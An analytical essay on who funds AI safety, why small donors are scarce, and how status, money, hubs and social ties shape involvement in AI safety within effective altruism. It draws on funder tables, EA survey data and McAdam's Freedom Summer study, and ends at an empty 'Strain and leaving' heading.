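Nuclear disarmament is the closest match to AI safety, since it also aims to prevent a catastrophe and nobody can point to a war that a donation prevented. The main difference is that people have seen photographs of Hiroshima and don't need a long argument to believe that a bomb can destroy a city. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons. Yet the cause has had few large donors, and the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the biggest, announced in 2021 that it would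 stop funding it.

Easily understood dangers can evidently attract crowds without raising much money. If this pattern holds more generally, personal ties and familiar institutions increase donations more than a clear idea of the threat does, and growing public worry about AI may bring in fewer donations than advocates hope. A comparison of four causes can't prove this, because they differ in too many other ways.

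### Who pays for AI safety

AI safety still has a great deal of money, because a few very rich people accept the cause. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders. Manifund, itself a grant-making platform, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through each other.

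| Funder | Who stands behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m |
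| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | Various, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy | About $17m | About $53m |

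The listed sums come to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The second total is probably too high, since Coefficient has allocated its $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. Even so, funding has grown a lot. Open Philanthropy had granted the field $330 million in all the years up to 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and it gave more than that in 2025 alone.

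Coefficient supplied over 70 per cent of the 2025 total. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, about as much as all other funders' listed giving for 2025 combined. Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through other funders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, he funded $29 million of the recommended grants and Tallinn funded $34 million.

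In July 2026 Fortune put Americans' charitable giving at a record $617 billion. The 2025 total for AI safety, some of which came from outside the United States, equals less than 0.1 per cent of that.

Public attention had brought in few new large donors by the summer of 2026. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been involved. Traditional foundations have been cautious. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, for meetings at which leading scientists from around the world discuss AI risk.

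This could change as people in the AI industry become rich. Nan Ransohoff, who writes about philanthropy, has estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to giving across all causes. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, cautions against relying on those numbers, given how donors' past pledges have turned out. But if giving follows social ties, some of the money is likely to go to AI safety, because many of the new donors will know people who work on it.

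### Why small donors are scarce

Manifund's list covers funders and leaves out people who give directly to a nonprofit, so small donors may contribute somewhat more than it suggests. They are still plainly a minor source. This may be because most people don't consider AI safety a proper charity, because nobody asks them to give, or because the field has little use for $50 donations.

Few of the large funders seek small donations. Coefficient wants partners who will give more than $250,000 a year. Longview's private funds are open to donors giving over $100,000, and it is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which took smaller gifts. Lightcone Commons has no strict minimum but wants donors who see a real chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. Manifund also accepts donations, but people need to know about it before they can give.

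In the Chicago experiment, residents who could direct a sponsor's dollar chose the hospital over the hazard centre by 21 to 1. But when collectors came to the door, 7 per cent of households gave to the hospital and 5 per cent to the hazard centre. This suggests that a charity hardly anyone would choose can still get money from strangers by asking in person, though not much. After costs, the collections raised 24 cents per household contacted for the hospital and nothing for the hazard centre. An AI safety nonprofit that expected similar results would do better to approach one rich donor than to go door to door.

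It may also have little need for small donations. Coefficient plans to give about $1 billion in 2026, which is 20 million times a $50 donation. If Coefficient would have paid for a project anyway, someone who gives the project $50 has in effect given Coefficient $50 to spend on something else.

This argument has exceptions. American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so a politician who wants to regulate AI needs many donors. A small donor who hears about a workshop next month can pay for it before a large funder has read the application. Some groups also need donors who have no stake in the companies those groups criticise. Funders are aware of this problem. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient says it donates its equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its policy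 grants independent.

Relying on a few donors is also risky. Campos and Schiff cite Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor whose business collapsed in 2022 amid fraud. They argue that a broader base of donors would make the field more resilient, and that without wide public support few people will join protests or call their representatives. So a $50 gift might matter more for the donor's later involvement than for the money, though they offer no evidence that donating leads to involvement.

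A shortage of requests for donations and a limited need for small sums explain the pattern at least as well as low legitimacy does. These explanations are hard to separate, because a charity that expects people not to understand its cause won't send out collectors. Researchers could test them by repeating the Chicago experiment with an AI safety group in place of the hazard centre, which nobody appears to have done. If the group did about as well as other unfamiliar charities, the main obstacle would be that nobody asks people to donate.

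### Attachment and expected impact

Suppose a man gives $1,000 every year to the hospice that looked after his wife. Nobody he knows would ask him to justify it, but an effective altruist might, arguing that the same money could do far more good elsewhere.

The case for giving by expected impact starts from Singer's claim that distance makes no moral difference. Which causes people feel attached to also depends on luck. A donor in a rich country is more likely to know someone with Parkinson's disease than someone with tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. A donor who needed an operation would compare surgeons carefully rather than choose the nearest, and those who favour expected impact think he should take as much care when strangers' lives are at stake.

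Defenders of attachment reply that the man owes the hospice something he doesn't owe a stranger. It cared for his wife, and it can only care for the next patient if people like him support it. Defenders also doubt that distant analysts know best. A neighbour can see whether the hospice is well run, and people close to a problem often understand things about it that don't show up in a spreadsheet. This is partly why some effective altruists favour giving cash to poor families and letting them decide how to spend it.

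Both sides can be partly right. He may really owe the hospice something and still have money to give elsewhere. Lake reports that reminding people of their moral values doesn't make them give more, so lecturing him on impartiality might lead him to stop giving to the hospice without giving to anyone else.

Even a donor who accepts the impartial view will struggle to compare AI safety with other causes. If the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would in expectation save 800,000 people now alive, at about $2,300 each. Singer's figures for the charities that effective altruists support, $1.4 billion for 340,000 lives, come to about $4,100 each, so AI safety looks better. If the reduction is one in 100,000, the cost rises to about $23,000 a life and AI safety looks much worse, at least to someone who doesn't count future generations. Nobody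 can measure which figure is closer, and those who think the OpenAI grant was harmful would say that some of the money has raised the risk.

Some people who work on AI safety give to global health instead, partly as a hedge against being wrong about AI. Others think hedging makes sense for a billion-dollar fund but not for individuals, who do better to give where they have specialist knowledge.

Attachment can also be a reason to support AI safety. Many people think that those who profit from something harmful should help repair the damage before they give to anything else. On that view, an engineer who got rich at an AI company has a special duty to fund AI safety work, even if she has never tried to estimate how many lives her money would save.

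## How status, jobs and money favour AI safety within effective altruism

At an EA conference, hardly anyone would ask an engineer why she gives to AI safety, while people who put other causes first may have to explain their choice more often. A student who led Columbia University's EA group wrote in 2023 that he had won approval in the movement for saying he cared about AI safety, but had to justify his dissent once he stopped putting it first.

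In a forum comment the same year, another member argued that the movement paid too little attention to the "social status gradients" that push people towards highly regarded causes such as AI safety. The commenter thought people sometimes couldn't tell whether they had taken a job because it was their best option or because it was secure and respected.

### Fellowships, funding and party talk

Most of the comment was a list of what a newcomer could get in 2023 by choosing AI safety or a related risk. Fellowships of one or two years supported people while they worked out a career. Courses and research programmes taught them the subject, and several universities, including Stanford and Harvard, had centres for it. For a while, funders also paid for people to spend a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area. The writer knew of few equivalents for other causes, though one programme for founding new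 charities took about 20 people a round. The writer made the list quickly from memory and expected some details to be wrong, so it is better evidence of how the movement looked to a member than of exactly what each cause offered.

AI safety programmes still offer generous terms. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, advertised $6,400 a month for its 12-week winter 2027 fellowship, or nearly $18,000 in total, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. For the autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS reported that over 80 per cent of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. Earlier in 2026, it said that it had had 446 fellows so far and that about 80 per cent of alumni worked in AI safety or security.

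A student who gets in therefore has a good chance of a year's income and then a job in the field. But these figures come from advertisements, and MATS presumably picks people who already want such jobs, so the figures don't show that the money changed anyone's mind. A skilled programmer could also earn more at a technology company. The stipend probably matters most to someone who would otherwise be a student or work for another charity.

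Student groups also receive money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, handed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, which tries to bring talented people into the field. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. Little of this goes directly to the students who run the groups. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship funding and mentorship*, a new group gets $500 to start and can then propose a budget. Some graduate organisers may receive a stipend.

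Funders may have good reasons to spend more on recruiting people for AI safety than for global health. One participant in the forum discussion of the Columbia case pointed out that a donor who wants to reduce poverty can pay people outside the movement to hand out bed nets. AI safety needs people who care enough to work out for themselves what to do. This could explain why global health still receives much more of the movement's money, as Robinson told AFP, while AI safety seems to offer its members more careers. Money spent on AI safety research mostly pays salaries, while the same amount spent on bed nets creates hardly any jobs for effective altruists.

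Another participant warned that a movement recruiting mainly for existential risk will fill up with people who work on it, whether or not it is the most important cause, and that newcomers may then take the number of these people as evidence that it is.

Another participant in the discussion said that AI risk dominated conversation at EA cocktail parties and that everything else already looked like an afterthought. This gives newcomers who want to join in a reason to read about AI before malaria.

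### The Columbia student group

The Columbia student first heard of the EA group as a freshman, through a rumour that it was a cult. A friend taking its introductory course told him each week what it had covered, and in the spring the student enrolled too. He felt he had found people who cared about improving the world. Three months after getting involved, he was in San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for people who build EA groups, and someone else had paid for the trip.

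He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings, but felt lost at the retreat. People kept bringing up ideas he had never come across, and he nodded and occasionally said they made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his mind after every conversation, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of the movement, he concluded that he had been too easily persuaded.

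He blamed the setting as much as the arguments. A newcomer on a five-day retreat has no time to look up counterarguments and can only disagree in front of strangers who seem to know each other. Participants are there to meet people, so staying in their rooms to read would defeat the purpose. The newcomer goes home thinking highly of the people he met and inclined to trust what they told him.

As president, he passed the pressure on. In the last week of one introductory course, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, and he later thought this should have made him question how they reached their answer. Instead, he urged them to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

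This could make a group more uniform even if nobody in it changed their mind. If the two who chose AI safety stay and the other three leave, everyone who runs next year's course will support AI safety. The president thought something like this was happening. Students who liked the early classes on poverty and animals but rejected the later ones on extinction could easily decide that they didn't belong in the movement.

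Funders also paid him what he called an outrageous amount to run the group. He said the money didn't make him take the role more seriously, and suggested paying organisers according to need or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. Another participant in the discussion worried that paying people too much could slowly bias their beliefs without their noticing.

The president was disillusioned when he wrote this, and admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended. He knew about other groups from talking to organisers at selective American universities. He also suspected that he was exaggerating the organisers' influence, since the students who became most involved tended to have similar views already. But AI risk had caught on at other campuses besides Columbia. Lizka (2023) noted in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that the newspaper had reported on the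 spread of AI risk at elite universities, mainly Stanford, and on the money behind student groups and fellowships.

William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he had also felt what seemed like social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that they might have been very different if he had been around different people. He thought the problem could be worse in local groups, because organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than they can count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He added that someone who believes the end of the world is near will see anyone who disagrees as useless at best.

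MacAskill also thought the movement was less uniform than it seemed. Leading researchers were often more uncertain than newcomers would guess, and most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, were sceptical of existential risk from AI. So students may have been conforming to a consensus that many senior people didn't share. He suggested AI safety should become a separate movement because he feared it would otherwise end up "eating EA".

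A former worker at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, objected to this, having come to AI safety through EA principles. But the account of the retreats also alarmed them, because the center's workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ideas. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but the former worker never heard them use these techniques to promote AI safety, and admired them for teaching people how to think without pushing a conclusion.

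### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in other causes. On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into AI. It thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and wanted to influence the outcome before governments settled on laws. The organisation acknowledged in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and that other causes would become more neglected as a result.

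80,000 Hours went further in July 2026. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) said that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. That year's AI models showed faster progress than the board's manager had expected, and the manager now believed that experienced people could do far more good by working on AI. The board still lists junior jobs in the three causes, largely in the hope that people will learn skills there and later move to AI. It also links to job boards that cover those causes better, because the manager accepts that 80,000 Hours could be wrong.

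The job board has some influence over who gets hired. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports about 181 new placements through the board, identified in a survey of 91 organisations. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from the board.

The manager didn't expect the change to drive many users away. Since the 2025 announcement, about 88 per cent of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, and 8 per cent only or mostly on others. But people can click only on what the board lists, and 80,000 Hours had already become more selective about other jobs in 2025, so the figures partly reflect its own earlier decision. An organisation that narrows its focus can lose some of the people who wanted something else, and then find that those who remain agree with it. The manager wrote that even a large fall in use would not have been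 enough reason to keep listing less promising jobs.

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours moved one of its forecasts later. It changed "AGI by 2030" in its announcement to "AGI within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It dropped the senior jobs a few months later. A delay of a few years hardly weakens the case for preparing, and the manager was also responding to models released in the meantime. Both points count against the sceptical view that its commitment to AI kept growing whatever the forecast.

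80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but had not yet specified them. A reader who posts as untanglerfish wanted it to name in advance the level of AI investment or progress below which it would return to a broader focus. Specifying such signs would make it easier to tell whether the organisation was following the evidence.

Another critic, who had attended EA retreats before 2023, thought 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. According to the critic, the field's most respected figures now set up think tanks and meet officials, and no longer spend time comparing causes or discussing their own donations. Organisers of local groups copy them, but skip the ethics that first brought many of those figures to AI. The critic illustrated this with a partly fictional account of a recent retreat, where only three or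 four of about 25 people were vegetarian and a talk on earning money to give away drew little interest.

If the critic is right, status, jobs and money now lead some people into AI safety and then out of EA. A reader of the essay explained why this might matter even to someone who cares only about extinction. Effective altruists gain status by reducing existential risk, so ambition and principle both encourage that work. People who work among officials or technology executives may gain more status from better products or the latest controversy, and lose interest in the danger that first drew them to AI.

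Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied to the critic that people have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. This is a fair defence for most organisations, since a charity that hands out bed nets doesn't have to reconsider every year whether malaria matters most. But many people go to a careers adviser for help choosing between causes, and the Columbia president suspected that members relied on 80,000 Hours for this more than they would admit.

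### What a hub adds

In a hub such as Berkeley, where MIRI is based, an AI safety researcher's colleagues may also be her friends and housemates, and one of them may advise the fund that pays her salary. If she begins to doubt the cause, she has more to lose by admitting it than she would in most cities, where her friends and colleagues are different people. She also hears about AI risk so often that she may forget how unusual it is to discuss it elsewhere.

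The Columbia president wondered why people suddenly took existential risk more seriously after moving to the Bay Area, and suspected that living there had much the same effect as a retreat. Programmes can add to this effect. MATS gives its fellows in Berkeley housing, meals and an office, so they may spend most of their waking hours with other people in the field. But people also have ordinary reasons to gather in one place, as film-makers do in Los Angeles. A newcomer can find a mentor and get criticism of an idea the same afternoon. Some people who change their minds after moving may have heard better arguments than they could find at home.

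The most detailed criticism of the "Berkeley bubble" comes from a forum essay by someone who thinks the field is basically right about the danger. The writer looked back at a public discussion from some years earlier about where MIRI should put its headquarters. In about 160 comments, people considered quiet walks, food delivery, ticks and mosquitoes, but hardly anyone asked what kinds of people they would never meet in each place. The choice came down to Berkeley or Bellingham, and the writer considered Bellingham a smaller and more remote version of Berkeley.

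According to the essay, the field loses allies this way. Many conservatives and free-market liberals already distrust unaccountable power, and might listen to a warning that a superintelligence could rule over voters, courts and markets. But people in parts of Berkeley risk losing friends, grants and status if they treat a conservative as an equal. The writer also criticised Yudkowsky's appearance on EconTalk, an economics podcast with many such listeners, because he gave them the usual arguments about badly designed goals instead of one that suited their politics.

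The writer relied mostly on public discussions and a little personal experience, and asked readers whether the essay exaggerated the effect of the bubble. Steve Bannon's signature on the 2025 letter against superintelligence suggests that people in the field can find allies on the right when they look for them. The essay is about how researchers argue and whom they work with, and it gives no reason to think they would worry less about AI if they lived in Boston.

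A hub can also make it harder to test ideas. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. Their hurry makes sense if they are right, but it means that fewer outsiders check their work, and outsiders are the most likely to notice an assumption that everyone in Berkeley shares.

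### Did the evidence persuade them?

Rewarding a belief doesn't make it false. Medical students who accept that germs cause disease get better marks and jobs than those who don't, and germs do cause disease. Committed effective altruists may have converged on AI safety because they looked into it and found the case convincing.

The best data on members' priorities comes from the EA Survey. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analysed about 1,850 responses from the latest wave. AI risk and global health shared first place, with about 70 per cent of respondents rating each as at least a near-top priority. 35 per cent called AI risk a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health. Ballan points out in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that engagement with the movement predicted people's priorities far better than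 anything else the researchers measured. An analysis of an earlier wave, *EA Survey*, also found a large gap.

| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of EA's resources they would give to longtermist causes, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Share they would give to causes that help people in the near term, 2024 | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Respondents who put only a longtermist cause first, earlier wave | 47% | 26% |
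| Respondents who put a near-term cause first, earlier wave | 13% | 31% |

The gap is real but much smaller than the Columbia president's experience suggests. He wrote that nearly every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety. In the survey, highly engaged members would give well under half of the movement's resources to all longtermist causes combined. They also rated animal welfare higher than less engaged members did, which ambition can't easily explain, since animal welfare has less money and fewer jobs to offer.

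The gap could also appear without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people join, of whom 30 favour AI safety and 70 favour something else. If 60 per cent of the first group become deeply involved but only 20 per cent of the second do, the committed core will have 18 AI safety supporters and 14 others, so the share favouring AI safety will be 56 per cent in the core, compared with 30 per cent among everyone who joined.

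Some members did change their minds. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents had switched causes since joining, and 54 per cent of those (about 23 per cent of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. The researchers warned against reading too much into the link between involvement and priorities, because their measures were imperfect.

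If members mostly conformed, we would expect different things from what we would see if evidence persuaded them.

| | If members conformed | If evidence persuaded them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opinion follows money, jobs and leaders' views | Opinion follows AI progress and new arguments |
| Private answers | Less support for AI safety than people show in public | About the same support |
| Informed outsiders | Most remain doubtful | Many reach the same view |
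| People who leave | They stop putting AI safety first | They still put it first |

The timing gives some support to both. Members' ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since 2015, so much of the change came before ChatGPT made AI's progress obvious to everyone. Leaders' views and funding may have driven that early rise, or members may have been persuaded by arguments that turned out to be far-sighted. After 2022, Bankman-Fried's collapse took a great deal of money out of the movement, including funding for AI safety. Ratings of many causes fell, but those of AI risk and animal welfare kept rising. If members' priorities had simply followed funding, we might have expected their interest in AI to fall too.

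Researchers disagree about what people in effective altruism privately think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. About 30 per cent thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, and about 35 per cent disagreed. Only about a quarter wanted those causes to be its main focus. Participants had predicted much more support from each other, which looks like pluralistic ignorance.

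A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, disputed part of this. In its larger samples, which included more than 500 people employed by EA organisations, the most involved members gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. The first team had also asked how promising each cause was, which let respondents call them all promising. Rethink Priorities made people choose between causes by asking how many resources each should get. The first team agreed that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide to action.

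Committed members are therefore not just pretending to support AI safety in front of their friends, though they may overestimate how widely others share their view. Researchers also can't detect sincere conformity from private answers. After his retreat, the Columbia president would have sincerely said in an anonymous survey that AI safety came first.

Informed outsiders are hard to find, because people who study AI risk for long enough tend to end up working on it. Hinton and Bengio made their names in AI research without help from effective altruists, and both came to fear extinction, though LeCun, who has much the same background, doesn't. The sceptics at the Global Priorities Institute knew the arguments well and worked close to the movement, but still weren't convinced in 2023. Pedersen and Moss found that members who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely to disagree that the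 movement should defer to mainstream experts. Some of them presumably thought those experts disagreed with them.

People who leave the movement give up some of its rewards, so their later opinions help show whether those rewards influenced their views. The Columbia president stopped putting AI safety first. Another participant in the same discussion had mostly withdrawn from EA and disliked how the movement discussed AI safety, but was still worried about it. Many others have dropped the EA label and kept working on AI, though they also kept their salaries and colleagues. A survey of former members who now work in unrelated fields would be a better test than these few cases.

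The rapid progress in AI during 2025 and 2026 strengthens the case for AI safety and makes it harder to explain today's support by conformity alone. People who join the field now can point to systems that barely existed when the Columbia group met, and most Americans who worry about AI have never been to an EA retreat. But recent progress can't show why people believed in AI risk in 2019. Even if they were right, they may have adopted the belief from others without working through the argument. Faster progress shows that AI is becoming powerful, but not that people will lose control of it or that any particular fellowship will help.

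Conformity also affects how much a newcomer can learn from agreement among committed members. Suppose each of ten members has a 70 per cent chance of endorsing AI safety as the top cause if it really is, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If they all judge independently and all endorse it, the odds that they are right improve by a factor of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or almost 4,800. If nine copied the first, the odds improve by a factor of only 2.3. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and a newcomer can't tell where from the number who agree. Asking each member what persuaded them helps. The Columbia president wished that experienced members would ask newcomers the same question, instead of being so pleased to hear "AI safety" that they sent them straight to the next programme.

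## How social surroundings affect who gets involved and who stays

Most people who start to worry about AI don't live in Berkeley and have never been to an EA retreat. An accountant in a small English town, for example, might have read Coxon's post in September 2026 and believed it. She could then say nothing, mention AI now and then, join a local group, give money, change career, move to a hub, or drop the subject. Her beliefs about AI could be the same in each case, so what she does may depend in large part on the people around her.

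### From worry to involvement

Someone who worries about AI will probably say nothing if her friends never talk about it, or laughed the last time somebody did. She is more likely to raise it now and then if one person close to her takes it seriously, because she can turn to that person after a conversation goes badly. If she has nobody to talk to about it and nothing obvious to do, she may drop the subject after a few weeks without having changed her mind.

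People worried about AI risk could find company and something to do in a local group, but their town may not have one. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by PauseAI's British branch, the branch launches groups in cities that already have enough keen volunteers. Some of PauseAI's new groups closed because one or two people got busy or moved away. Many who join have never campaigned for anything. Some of PauseAI's early volunteers still felt awkward discussing AI risk with their families, and a group at least lets such people practise with each other.

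People can give money without telling anyone, though a spouse who finds the cause absurd may object to a large gift. Changing career is easier for people whose friends have already done it, because they hear about jobs and can ask what the work is like. It may also take savings or a supportive family. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, had worked in deep learning for about ten years before he spent two years campaigning full-time without pay. People are most likely to move to a hub if they have a job or friends there and little to keep them at home.

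Much of this is informed guesswork, since no study seems to have followed people newly worried about AI to see what they do. But a sociologist has studied how people move from belief to action in a far more dangerous cause.

### Freedom Summer

In 1964, American civil rights groups recruited students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. Segregationists murdered three of the campaigners in June, just as the project was starting. Doug McAdam later found the application forms, and in a 1986 paper he compared 720 participants with 241 applicants who withdrew.

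Everyone in the comparison had volunteered for the project, so nearly all presumably believed in it. The forms also asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their summer, which helped McAdam work out who knew whom. Those who went belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. *Activism and social linkages* (2017) adds that those who went were not noticeably more committed to the project than those who withdrew. Their ties put them in a better position to act on their commitment.

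Ties could help people follow through. A student whose roommate is also going has someone to travel with, hears about the preparations, and would have to tell the roommate in person that he was pulling out. But people who join many organisations may also be more determined in ways that an application form doesn't show. The comparison also leaves out everyone who sympathised with the project but never applied, and they may have differed from the volunteers in their beliefs as well as their friends.

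About two decades later, McAdam collected questionnaires from 212 participants and 118 no-shows. *Activism and social linkages* reports that the volunteers who were still active had stronger ties to organisations and to other activists than those who had stopped. Such ties may help keep people active, but activists who give up also tend to lose touch with other activists.

In a later paper, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen (1993) pointed out that everyone has many relationships at once and that some of them discourage joining. The accountant's friend may want her to come to a march on Saturday while her husband wants her at home.

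Going to Mississippi was far riskier than marching against superintelligence, so people probably need less support from friends to march. But if students who already believed in civil rights were much more likely to go when they knew others who were going, we shouldn't expect a rise in the number of people worried about AI to produce a matching rise in the number who do something about it.

### How people find effective altruism

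In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9 per cent of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. Of the 201 people who gave details about the person they knew, about a third named a friend and a sixth a family member.

Fewer than one in five people first heard of effective altruism (EA) through personal contact, but 45 per cent said it had been important in getting them involved. That share differed widely between committed and casual members.

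| 2024 EA Survey | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA from a personal contact | 15.6% | 19.9% |
| Personal contact was important for getting involved | 26.5% | 60.9% |
| An EA group was important | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| 80,000 Hours was important | 55.8% | 62.1% |

The pattern has been fairly stable. In *EA Survey 2022*, about the same share of respondents as in 2024 (44 per cent) called personal contact important for getting involved, though a higher share than in 2024 (22.6 per cent) had first heard of the movement through a personal contact.

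The sociologist Damon Centola argues that people can pick up news from a single acquaintance or podcast, but usually adopt demanding or controversial behaviour only after several people they trust have done so. He calls the second pattern complex contagion, and it would explain why people can hear about a cause without joining it. The accountant can learn about AI risk from her phone, but she may not protest outside an office until two or three friends have done it.

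The survey results are consistent with this theory but don't test it. Highly engaged members go to more events and meet more effective altruists there, so their friendships may be a result of their involvement. The survey also has no equivalent of McAdam's no-shows, because it left out the many people who have a friend in EA but never joined. Finally, the figures cover EA as a whole, and someone who took up AI safety after reading the news in 2026 may have become involved in quite a different way.

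### Moving towards people who agree

A person who cares about AI and gets no support at home has a reason to spend more time with people who agree with her, and perhaps to move near them. If many people do this, fewer people in ordinary places could be left to talk about AI risk, and the next worried person there would have even less company.

Suppose 20 people in a town worry about AI and talk about it. Each has 50 friends, relatives and colleagues who know nobody else who does, so 1,000 people know exactly one person who worries about AI. If one in a hundred of those 1,000 gets involved each year, ten more people join annually.

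Now suppose the ten advocates who lack support at home move to a hub. The ten who remain know 500 people, so the town gains only five newcomers a year. In the hub, each mover also gets to know 50 people, but 45 of them already work on AI safety and share the mover's views. The ten movers therefore know only 50 uninvolved people, which yields one newcomer every two years. Total recruitment falls from 10 people a year to 5.5. At the end of the year the town has 15 advocates when it could have had 30, so a newcomer there is more likely to feel alone and leave as well.

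The numbers are invented, and the example ignores that people who move away stay in touch with their families. Its weakest step is the first, that people with unsupportive friends and families are likelier to move to a hub. McAdam's study gives some reason to think that people are recruited through others they know, but there don't seem to be any data on this step. People may move simply because that's where the jobs are. A programme such as MATS could find out by asking applicants how people at home feel about their plans, then comparing those who accept a place with those who turn it down.

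Some people in the field have argued about whether this sorting matters. In an online discussion about moving the rationalists' hub away from the Bay Area, an outsider living in New Orleans advised the rationalists to go home instead. The outsider thought that one person could achieve more where nobody else was trying, and that most of the world would care little about Catholicism if all Catholics lived in Rome.

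A participant in another discussion took nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI risk resembles nuclear war, which a few people work on full-time, so telling your mother-in-law about it won't help. If so, the field loses little when an advocate leaves a small town, and it gains a better researcher. The person who started that discussion replied that politicians pay more attention when the public cares. Both could be right, because a technical researcher needs expert colleagues and a campaign for new laws needs voters in many constituencies.

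Hubs can also make a cause more visible to the public. London has hundreds of AI safety researchers, and *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that the city has consistently had bigger AI protests than any other. PauseAI UK's organiser warned that many other things could explain this. London's size and its status as a national capital may also play a part.

### Giving away 81 per cent

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple with three children, show how much people can give when those around them approve. They had been giving away half their income since 2014. In 2025, by their own account, they gave 81 per cent, or $142,488. Kaufman writes in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that they drew $72,000 from their ordinary savings that year to donate more.

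Kaufman believes the next few years may decide whether very powerful AI turns out to be a disaster. He also thinks savings will probably be of little use to them, because money won't help if AI goes very badly, and everyone will have plenty if it goes very well. Savings would improve their lives only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he considers increasingly unlikely.

The couple weren't risking poverty, because they would have about $1 million left after paying off their house, and they rent out parts of it. They also used to give more in dollars. The accounts Kaufman published in 2022, when he was leaving a job at a big technology company, show donations of $440,004 in today's money. He now works for a nonprofit on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics.

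Most couples who gave away four-fifths of their income would have to explain why. On the EA Forum, readers of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* called one couple's decision to do this impressive and thanked Kaufman for his openness. One admirer with much smaller retirement savings said the post had made them slightly anxious and wondered whether to stop pushing themselves to donate more. Praise for one household's sacrifice can evidently put some pressure on others, even when the donor doesn't intend it.

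Their ties to the movement seem to have affected how much they gave. When Kaufman took a large pay cut to join the nonprofit, the couple planned to donate a smaller share of their income. Wise (2024) says in *Still donating half* that they decided to keep giving half after FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Donors with no connection to EA would be very unlikely to give more because a cryptocurrency exchange had failed.

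But Wise traces her interest in donating to her teens and early twenties, so her friends in EA may have sustained a commitment she already had. The couple also agree with each other, which may matter more than what forum readers say. Not all of their money goes to AI safety charities, and Kaufman says they have lately prioritized political donations.

### Strain and leaving

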